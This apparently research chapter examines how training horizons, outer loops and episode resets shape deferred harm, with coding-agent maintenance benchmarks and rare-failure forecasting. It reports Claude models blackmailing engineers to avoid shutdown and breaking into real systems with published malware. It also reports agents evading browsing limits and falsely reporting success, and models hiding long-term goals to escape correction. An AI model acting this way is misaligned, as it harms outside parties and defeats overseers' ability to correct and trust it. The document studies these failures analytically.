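A model trained on short episodes may also learn to take later consequences into account if its rewards are based on forecasts, such as those Ngo discussed. Suppose an overseer scores each new feature of a program by how many users it is likely to attract over the next year. A model that learns to make the same estimate will choose features that attract users long after its episode ends. It may do this only to get a high score now, in which case its objective is short-term even though it predicts far ahead. But attracting users may also become its objective, and its training doesn't favor either aim.

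A bad goal may earn more reward if it is long-term. Suppose an agent at a water treatment plant has learned to want as little chemical in the water as possible, although its trainers reward it for clean water. If it cares only about today, it underdoses and scores badly. If it cares about the coming years and understands how training works, it may dose correctly for now so that training doesn't change its goal. Training on daily scores could therefore favour the long-term version of the wrong goal. It could also correct the goal, and nobody knows in general which change is easier for training to make. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes goals beyond the episode that arise independently of this strategy from those that arise because the strategy earns more reward.

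A model might sacrifice reward to benefit its successors because it infers that its predecessors, which reason the same way it does, did the same for it. Strict training should remove this behavior, since it lowers the model's score on the current episode.

### An outer loop that rewards patience

These routes are mostly speculative, but Krueger and colleagues demonstrated another in experiments. Regularly copying the best-scoring agents (the *outer loop*) could produce patience even though each agent's ordinary learning (the inner loop) used γ = 0.

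To find out why, the researchers replaced the copying with an outer loop that adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the last T steps. The agents became patient only when T was greater than 1. The task and the inner loop stayed the same, so this is unusually direct evidence that the span over which a training process adds up reward can affect how patient an agent becomes. (With the original copying method, agents sometimes cooperated even when T was 1, because an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is enjoying the benefit.)

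The same thing happened in a prediction task that involved no choice of actions. On each step, a system guessed two random numbers that both averaged 0, so its best guess for each was 0. But a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict on the next step. A guess of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the average squared error now, so it lowers the total error if it reduces the next error by more than that. Systems almost never learned to do this under ordinary training, but often did when training used an outer loop and many copies.

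The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Every ten steps, the outer loop compared 20 recommenders by how accurately they predicted clicks. With this selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed their users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. At low accuracy, they caused less change than recommenders without an outer loop, and they caused more only above 60% accuracy. Moving recommenders between groups of users, which had worked in the simpler tasks, did not work well here.

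The longer horizon did not protect users. The outer loop selected for accurate predictions, so the recommenders that made people easier to predict did best. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people's preferences is not the same as having an incentive to preserve them. An agent that gains a longer horizon by accident will use it for whatever its training selects for, which may be unrelated to avoiding harm.

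### Short chats and long tasks

Evidence from large language models is less direct. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In these tests the models acted on their own with software tools, but their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that this training left gaps, and that the models relied on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the prompt called the AI by a name other than Claude.

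This might suggest that short exchanges can't prepare a model for long tasks. But a different set of chats worked very well. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of data and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Further training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI avoiding harm in similar dilemmas | 15% |
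| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about values | about 3% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |

In the advice chats, the user makes the decision and the model only talks. Training on them nevertheless changed what the model did when it could act. It also improved the model's results on a broader set of tests more than training on the much larger sets of dilemmas did. These results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

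A model's answers after this training show what concern about harm might look like without a wish to survive. In one test, the model considered using an employee's affair to stop its replacement. It rejected this as coercion, considered several other ways to delay the replacement, and then accepted the replacement as the company's legitimate decision. The scenario was fictional, and a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice. Still, the result is some evidence that developers can strengthen a model's ethical reasoning without also making it try to preserve itself.

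Kutasov and colleagues did not isolate the effect of episode length. Their datasets differed in content, quality and format, and they did not compare the same lessons in short and long episodes. Their results show that short exchanges can teach values that a model applies in a longer task. But the harms in their tests were immediate, so the results don't show whether a model would also apply those values to harm that occurs after the task ends. The researchers also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in tasks that encourage it, such as one where an agent scores higher whenever it skips maintenance.

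### Reckless behaviour in long runs

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find secret information on a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

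Anthropic describes the models as reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve their task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. At first sight, the models resemble the agent in the argument for neglect, which ignores whatever doesn't count toward its score.

However, the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the break-ins happened while the models were still working. An agent that wanted to find as many secrets as possible over the next century could have acted the same way. The models gave too little weight to other people's systems, which is a fault in what an objective covers, whatever its time horizon.

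Further experiments with Claude Opus 4.7 support this reading. The researchers replayed part of its run and changed the evidence it saw. When they added a public record showing that the target was real, the model still accessed the system in about 67% of attempts. A banner marking it as a live production system instead lowered the figure to about 23%, and a note from the system's operator lowered it to 0%. The model responded far more to signs that it lacked permission than to evidence that the harm would be real.

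The assessment doesn't isolate the effect of episode length either. Anthropic investigated why the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and found no single cause for this bias. It also took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it on a wider range of exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, average bias fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. These exercises changed what the model earned reward for, so the improvement doesn't show whether episode length matters.

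To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, totaling the reward after an hour for some copies, a day for others and a simulated month for the rest. The overseers would need the same information in every case, so that differences in their knowledge didn't affect the results. The researchers would then test how all the copies treat harms that arrive after more than a month.

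The development of Mythos 5 also included a real but weak outer loop. Anthropic trained one version with early exercises of this kind and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A single choice between two versions selects far less strongly than the repeated copying that Krueger and colleagues used. But developers make such choices for every new model, partly based on how it performs in people's work, which can take longer to judge than any one episode.

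### Pressure to lengthen episodes

Developers may also lengthen the horizon deliberately, in response to the faults of short-horizon agents. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for how well its program runs in the first hour after release. An agent that cares only about this reward has reason to hide errors, alter logs or discourage complaints during that hour. If the company discovers this weeks later, it would naturally mark those runs as failures and train on them. But the agent's reward would then depend on what people find out weeks after release.

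The agent could then stop tampering, or tamper only in ways nobody will discover. The second response requires it to care about the later investigation, so the company may have created a long-term goal while trying to fix a short-term task.

Selection alone could have a similar effect. Imagine 100 candidate models, of which 90 tamper with the first hour's measurements and 5 would never tamper. The other 5 have long-term goals and behave well for now to avoid detection. If later checks remove the 90 that tamper, half of the remaining models have hidden long-term goals, compared with 5% at the start. Both remaining kinds pass the checks, and their behavior won't differ until a model gets a chance to tamper without being caught.

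This story depends on companies continuing to train away the symptoms. They may be more careful, because an AI system that falsifies reports harms its owner much as a dishonest employee would. But a quick fix that removes the visible problem is tempting, and the owner has less reason to look for the hidden problem if it mostly threatens other people.

Carlsmith argues that AI systems supervised over fairly short periods could do much useful safety research, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and drafting papers. Very long episodes also have practical drawbacks. If a score arrives after a year, developers have to wait that long for it, and it is a poor measure of any one action's effect because it also depends on the weather, the market and many other people's decisions. But Carlsmith accepts that short-horizon systems may not be competitive with systems trained directly on long-term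 results, and thinks people may well build the latter anyway.

The developers of the most capable models rarely publish how long their training episodes last. Experiments on the subject use very short episodes, such as the two-step language-model tasks in *MONA*. Commercial training seems to be moving towards longer and more varied work. Kutasov and colleagues write that laboratories have greatly expanded training on the outcomes of tasks, and warn that the usual chat-based safety data may no longer generalize as well as it did. Anthropic is adapting its safety tests to include runs of thousands of turns. Even if training episodes grew as long as Anthropic's 34-hour security exercise, they would end long before a water plant's filters showed a season's wear.

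## Do coding agents leave problems for later work?

Developers now give AI agents one job after another in the same *repository*, the folder that holds a program's code and its history. A job usually counts as done when the new code passes its *tests*, which are small programs that run the code and check the results. If the change breaks something those tests don't cover, or makes the program harder to modify, it can cause trouble as soon as the next day for whoever edits the code, whether that is a person or another run of the same agent.

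Software is a good place to look for deferred harm because the damage appears quickly and researchers can repeat the same later task from different starting code. The rewards used to train coding agents also fit the argument for neglect fairly well. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), several systems that learn to fix reported bugs are rewarded mainly for passing tests on the current fix. Such a reward can reflect damage that the tests catch, but not whether the code will be hard to extend later.

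*Technical debt* is the extra work that a change made to meet an immediate need creates later. A *regression* is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. If an agent copies a plant's dosing formula into five files to save time, it creates technical debt, because every later correction will take five edits. The change is also a regression if one of the copies rounds the dose wrongly and an old test fails as a result.

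### The same job from two starting points

The cleanest experiment so far is SWE-Maintain, an October 2026 benchmark that Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* It contains 100 short histories from 50 real Python repositories, each with three jobs in the order the original developers did them. An agent does the second and third jobs twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code it wrote in the earlier jobs. The instructions, model and tests are the same both times. The agent starts every job with no memory of the last one, so only the code carries over.

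Five coding systems, each tested with two language models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new job 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the first job, where both starting points are identical, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second job to 7.2 on the third, when the code contained two of the agent's changes instead of one.

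People who maintain software also want the old features to keep working. When success required passing the tests of all earlier jobs as well, the gap widened to 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then split the runs by the condition of the code that the agent had left for itself:

| Later jobs | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
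| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Same, and the new job is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

The 1.9% figure partly reflects how success is defined, since an agent that inherits a failing test can't succeed unless it repairs the fault. But even when only the new task counted, agents on the same jobs succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

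The gap disappears in the last row. That row excludes ten jobs that an earlier change had happened to complete and 18 that the researchers couldn't check. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so any disadvantage that agents' working code creates for the next agent here is probably no more than half a point. In this experiment, the agents harmed later work mainly by leaving things that didn't work, not by writing code that was hard to build on.

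Many of those things had never worked. The agents solved about 43% of the first jobs, averaged over the ten combinations, so more than half of the second jobs began with the first one unsolved. Of all the inherited failures, 28% came from runs that had produced no valid change, 38% came from code that ran but gave wrong results, and 26% involved missing or mismatched names. Some of the naming failures may only mean that the agent chose a different name than the developers did.

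One agent had to add a function that reads a list of changes from text. Its function dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the tests. The agent's next task was to make another part of the program accept text. It copied the mistake from its earlier function and failed again, but it completed the same task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

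The agents never saw the tests, so they had no direct way to learn that an earlier job had failed. Most teams keep their tests in the repository, where an agent can run them after each change. Pan and colleagues recommend this, and it would probably have prevented some of the damage. The jobs were also small. The developers' changes had a median length of 17 lines, in repositories with a median of 1,744 lines, so problems had little chance to build up over two earlier jobs.

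### Programs that agents write from scratch

Messy code can build up more in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), where the agent writes the whole program. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and must extend its earlier code. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, then a way to match code by structure, and finally support for three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it.

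Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. *Structural erosion* measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every added branch or loop. Each function gets a mass,

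mass = CC × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose a program has one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent adds a feature by enlarging the big function to a CC of 30 and 144 lines, that function's mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent instead writes five more functions like the small ones, erosion falls to 0.4.

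Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared helper function would have been enough.

None of the 15 models passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% excluding tests from earlier checkpoints. So at nearly half of the checkpoints where its new work was correct, it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint.

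To see whether human programmers do the same, the researchers measured up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each of 473 open-source Python repositories:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The last row compares steps of different sizes, since a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a commit may change only a few lines. Also, most of the human projects were already established, while the agents were starting new programs under a prompt that told them only to satisfy the specification. These problems probably don't explain all of the difference in level, which is large, but they make the "five times faster" figure from the last row less reliable.

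Asking for better code helped, but only partly. One prompt told agents to avoid huge functions, deep nesting and needless checks, and another told them to plan first. In their abstract, Orlanski and colleagues report that this reduced initial erosion and verbosity by up to a third, but in their results they report reductions of up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. Averaged over whole runs with three GPT models, the first prompt lowered erosion by 34–57% and verbosity by 27–34%. "A third" is therefore about right for verbosity but too low for erosion.

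The prompts did not stop code quality from declining. The two measures still rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the first prompt ended with cleaner code than it started with. The share of checkpoints at which agents passed all tests also fell, by 2.4 points with the first prompt and 3.6 with the second, and each checkpoint cost about 12% more.

### Following real projects for longer

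*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 100 stretches of real project history, which took the original developers an average of 233 days each. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second changes the code, and they repeat this up to 20 times. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the histories without a regression. Only two, both from the Claude Opus series, completed more than half without one.

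Their score works like discounting in reverse. If a(i) is the progress after round i, as a share of the distance to the finished project, the score is

(γ·a(1) + γ²·a(2) + … + γᴺ·a(N)) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

with γ at 1 or above, so that later rounds count for more. Take two invented agents, one whose progress over three rounds is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and one that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.6. At γ = 1 the first scores higher, 0.50 to 0.47. At γ = 1.5 the second does, 0.51 to 0.47. When Chen and colleagues raised γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. They suspect differences in training, but have no direct evidence for this.

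They also found that all 20 models changed fewer lines than the human developers and scored worse on a standard index of maintainability. They concluded that the models make the smallest change that satisfies the task. But their prompt told the programming agent to make only necessary changes and forbade it to run tests. These instructions may have caused both the short changes and some of the regressions.

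*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) compared isolated and continuous work on 98 larger jobs from seven repositories. Models scored above 80% when each job started from the developers' code, but when they had to keep building on their own code, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%. The score combines recall, the share of required new behaviour that works, with precision, the share of an agent's effects on tests that fixed rather than broke them. As the work went on, agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but precision levelled off because old breakages piled up. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated jobs and 21.1% on continuous ones.

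### Projects that adopted Cursor

Outside benchmarks, people review agents' work and can throw it away. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in these projects with changes in similar projects over the same months. For example, if complexity rose 50% among adopters and 10% among the others, only the difference would count as an effect of Cursor. The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without Cursor.

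Adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3% and code complexity rose by 41.6%, and both stayed up. Much of this came from the projects getting bigger. With size and pace taken into account, the effect on warnings disappeared, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

He et al. also estimated how much such debt slows a project. By their coefficients, doubling a project's complexity reduces the code added in the next month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings reduces it by about 33%. (They report 64.5% and 50.3%, but those are the increases in added code from halving each measure.) A 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce added code by about 22%, too little to cancel the early gain. The researchers think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor, but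 they could see only whether a project contained a Cursor settings file, not how much anyone used the tool.

### Worse code with no measured cost

SlopCodeBench and the Cursor study found that code gets worse by standard measures, whereas SWE-Maintain found that the next agent does no worse as long as the code works. These results are compatible because the measures poorly predict whether the next job succeeds. In SlopCodeBench, the correlation between a program's erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was close to zero (−0.018). Erosion's correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167, compared with 0.502 for the number of lines of code. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of agents' changes, such as size and complexity, and none predicted when working code would hold back the next agent, although they had only 36 such cases.

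A messy function may also hinder an agent less than it hinders a person. A language model can read 240 lines in seconds, and seven near-identical branches are tedious but not difficult. If so, messy code would mainly cause problems for human reviewers, and none of these benchmarks included any. Alternatively, the problems may appear only after many more changes than the three in SWE-Maintain.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the reassuring result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed the bodies of some functions from real programs and had agents write new ones. They kept only versions that passed the same existing tests as the human originals, then gave an agent follow-on work on both the agent-written and human versions. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13.1 points.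 It did better in three and equally well in one. Here too, standard code metrics mostly failed to explain the difference. The best predictors were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the existing tests had missed.

This conflicts with SWE-Maintain, and the reason isn't clear. Patel and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and ran each case only once. Models may also have seen the human versions during training, which would make those versions easier for them to work with, though Pan and colleagues' study has the same weakness and found no such advantage. One of Pan and colleagues' cases resembles the pattern Patel's group found. An agent updating a scheduling program for a newer version of Python fixed only the lines its job touched, whereas the developer had fixed the problem throughout the file. The agent's code passed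 the tests for that job and the next, but when newer code that relied on the wider fix was added, 8 of 10 tests failed.

"Passes all earlier tests" is therefore a good sign but not a guarantee, and how good a sign it is depends on the tests.

### A short objective, too little skill or too little information

An agent that cares only about the current job would leave some of this damage behind. So would an agent that wants the program to last for years but makes mistakes, and so would a skilled and well-meaning one that doesn't know what the program will need next.

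Lack of skill explains much of the trouble coding agents leave for later work. The agents in SWE-Maintain failed more than half of the first jobs, even though they had every reason to succeed at them. Deng and colleagues had a language model trace Claude Opus 4.6's failures to their origins, and it attributed about 57% to logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but made the change incorrectly. An agent with a longer-term objective would make such errors too, though it might check its work more carefully.

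The copied line-splitting mistake is also hard to attribute to a short-term objective. Inherited faults made the new job harder, so even an agent that cared only about that job would have gained by repairing them. The agent didn't know, or didn't work out, that the code was faulty.

Other results fit a short objective better. When a prompt asked for cleaner code, GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half, so it could write cleaner code but didn't by default. This doesn't quite prove indifference to the future, because the default prompt told it to satisfy the specification and added "That is all you need to do", which a cooperative programmer might also take as permission to be quick. The cleaner code also passed fewer tests, so care for the future may have hurt performance on the current job, as it does for the water-plant agent that stops to clean its filter.

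Missing information about both past and future work matters. In SWE-Maintain, the agents couldn't see what earlier jobs had required. In SlopCodeBench, the agents didn't know at the first checkpoint that the search tool would later have to handle six languages. Human developers can't see the future either, but they often know a project's plans and remember which parts caused trouble last time.

### Newer models

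Within each company's range, Chen and colleagues found that newer models always scored higher on long-term maintenance, and that models from 2026 had made the largest gains. On SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus went from 25.85% to 36.29% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, using the same software. The quality of the code has improved less evenly:

| SlopCodeBench, default prompt | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
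|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's models wrote steadily cleaner code, while the code from Anthropic's models got slightly messier. Models therefore don't seem to write cleaner code automatically as they get better at coding, and how each company trains its models probably matters.

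More recent models still have trouble with long sequences. *Multi-step SWE*, from November 2026, tested nine frontier models on 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own code. The models often passed single steps but rarely completed a whole task. When they failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. They stopped because they believed they had finished, unlike the models that give up because they misjudge how much room they have left.

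It is still unknown whether training on long sequences of jobs would help, because none of these studies compared a model trained that way with one trained on single jobs. The closest comparison is between GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.2-Codex, a version specialised for coding. GPT 5.2-Codex scored lower on SWE-Milestone, 13.46% against 23.30%, and Deng and colleagues suggest that getting better at isolated jobs doesn't necessarily make a model better at maintaining a program. But the two models may also differ in many other ways.

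### An experiment to separate the causes

SWE-Maintain's method could help separate the three explanations. Researchers would give an agent a first job under four conditions. They would tell it either that its score depends on this job alone or that it also depends on how well a second agent does the next five jobs. They would also either show it those five jobs in advance or hide them. The second agent would be the same in every condition and would know nothing about the first agent's instructions.

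| When the second agent does better | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Whenever the first agent's score includes the later jobs, even with the list hidden | The first agent could write better code but had no reason to |
| Whenever the first agent sees the list, even if its score covers only its own job | The first agent lacked information about future needs |
| Only when the score includes the later jobs and the agent sees the list | It lacked both |
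| In none of the versions | It lacked the skill, or ignored what it was told about its score |

The researchers could separate the two possibilities in the last row by training copies of the model on such sequences, rewarding some after each job and others only for the results of all six. If the second group did better, that wouldn't prove that its objective had changed, because training on later results might also teach new skills. To check, the researchers could tell the trained agents that the repository will be deleted after the current job. An agent that had learned to aim at later results would probably stop taking extra care, while one that had only learned to write better code would carry on as before.

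An easier first step would be to repeat SWE-Maintain and let the agents run the tests from earlier jobs. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents built on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, already labels each failure as inherited or newly introduced and checks whether the agent noticed it. If agents can see a failing test from an earlier job and leave it alone because nobody asked them to fix it, a lack of skill or information would not be a good explanation.

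## How does harm add up across many episodes and copies?

A small fault left by a coding agent does limited damage to one repository. But companies run the same model in many episodes, and a strict limit on the harm in each episode doesn't limit the total. If each episode causes some harm with probability p, N episodes cause it N × p times on average. A one-in-a-million harm therefore happens about 1,000 times in a billion episodes.

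A popular system reaches a billion episodes quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, a one-in-a-million harm would happen about 1,200 times a week. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its services for developers were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At 10,000 tokens per episode, that is a billion episodes every 11 hours.

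### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose developers run 10,000 test episodes and see no harm. If the true rate of harm per episode is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, and a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 harmful episodes in a billion. To rule out rates above one in a million, the developers would need about three million episodes without harm.

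This calculation assumes that the test episodes are an independent random sample of the episodes the model will encounter in use. If the developers test 100 situations 100 times each, they have 10,000 runs but only 100 situations. Even if no run fails, the model could still fail reliably in up to 3% of all situations.

A model's rate of misbehavior can differ enormously between situations, so an average over all episodes is a poor guide to the situations that bring out a fault. To look for more cases like the four break-ins by Claude models described earlier, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It found no other case as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude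 Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a separate security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 times, it would pass most single-answer tests, but the request's elicitation probability is 0.1%.

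The method relies on a pattern that Jones and colleagues found in the most dangerous queries. If p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then −ln(p) often shrinks as a power of n. In the invented example below, −ln(p) halves each time n grows tenfold, so a test of 1,000 queries is enough to forecast the last two rows.

| One query in n | −ln(p) | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 0.00001% |
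| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 (forecast) | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 (forecast) | 37% |

The researchers score each query as −ln(−ln(p)) and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend the line to the size of the deployment.

The forecast also gives the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

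1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·…·(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast whether older Claude models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also varied the instructions that set a model up for a job, and forecast how likely the worst set was to make it choose an action such as seeking power. These forecasts were off by 0.05 on average,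 compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

The largest deployment they simulated was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and its queries came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors can occur when a rare kind of query appears in deployment but not in the test. If one query in 100,000 concerns a type of filter that the model misunderstands, a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss it, and the scores on ordinary queries may carry no information about it.

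Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves so that their worst failures followed the line more closely. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures more directly by devoting more of their sampling to half-written answers that seem likely to end in one.

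All of these methods miss deferred harm that the evaluator doesn't foresee when judging an answer.

### Harms with a threshold

Adding up cases works only if each case does about the same damage. Suppose 1,000 agents each release one unit of waste into a reservoir that can tolerate 100. Every release passes a safety check for whether it would exceed the limit by itself, but together the releases total ten times the limit.

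Better prediction may not solve this. If all 1,000 agents are going to release their waste, each can correctly predict that its own unit will make no difference, because the other 999 units are enough to make the reservoir fail. Only a check that covers all the releases together can detect the problem.

A harm that looks trivial in one episode may have such a threshold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

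That judgement covers the cases found in one company's tests and internal work. An office can easily discard one false form, but if its staff can check 100 a day and a widely used model sends 1,000, genuine forms will go unread. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, a measure that covers many episodes at once.

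### Copies that repeat the same mistake

When many people do the same job, some of their errors cancel out. If 1,000 plant operators each misjudge the right dose by about 10%, independently and in both directions, their errors average out to about 0.3%. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if the model sets the dose 10% too high for a certain type of plant, every copy at such a plant will tend to make the same error.

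Partial correlation is enough to prevent most of the cancelling. If a typical error has size σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error in the average of N doses is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With σ at 10% and ρ at only 0.1, this never falls below about 3.2%, however many copies there are.

Correlation makes harms happen together without changing the expected number. Suppose each of 1,000 plants has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, so that one plant fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more plants fail on the same day is about one in ten million. If a shared error makes them all fail together or not at all, that chance rises to one in 1,000. If a region can cope with nine failures in a day but not ten, the shared error makes disaster about 10,000 times as likely.

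Real copies are less uniform than this, because models choose their words partly at random and work in different situations. In the UK exercise, 34 of the 43 runs stayed within scope. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

One update can correct a shared error in every copy, but a delay before the harm appears removes much of this advantage. If overdosing ruins a filter after 90 days, 1,000 plants that overdose daily will have done so 90,000 times before the first filter fails.

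### What resets hide

In the usual theory of episodic training, every episode starts from the same state. A simulated plant might begin each day with a clean filter and an empty reservoir, whatever the agent did the day before. In a real plant, the dirt in the filter and the waste in the reservoir carry over from one day to the next.

Suppose the plant releases one unit of waste a day and the reservoir clears 0.5% of its contents a day. The level rises towards 200 units and passes the limit of 100 on day 139. If training resets the reservoir every day, the level never rises above one unit. The agent could train for a million simulated days without encountering a polluted reservoir, so it can't learn from experience that small releases add up. It also never learns how to act when the reservoir already holds 99 units and one more release is far more serious than usual.

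Researchers can expose this kind of harm by letting the results of one episode carry over into the next, as SWE-Maintain did with agents' code. Some also train agents without resets. Otherwise, the designers have to learn about the build-up some other way and penalise each release themselves.

### A budget for harm

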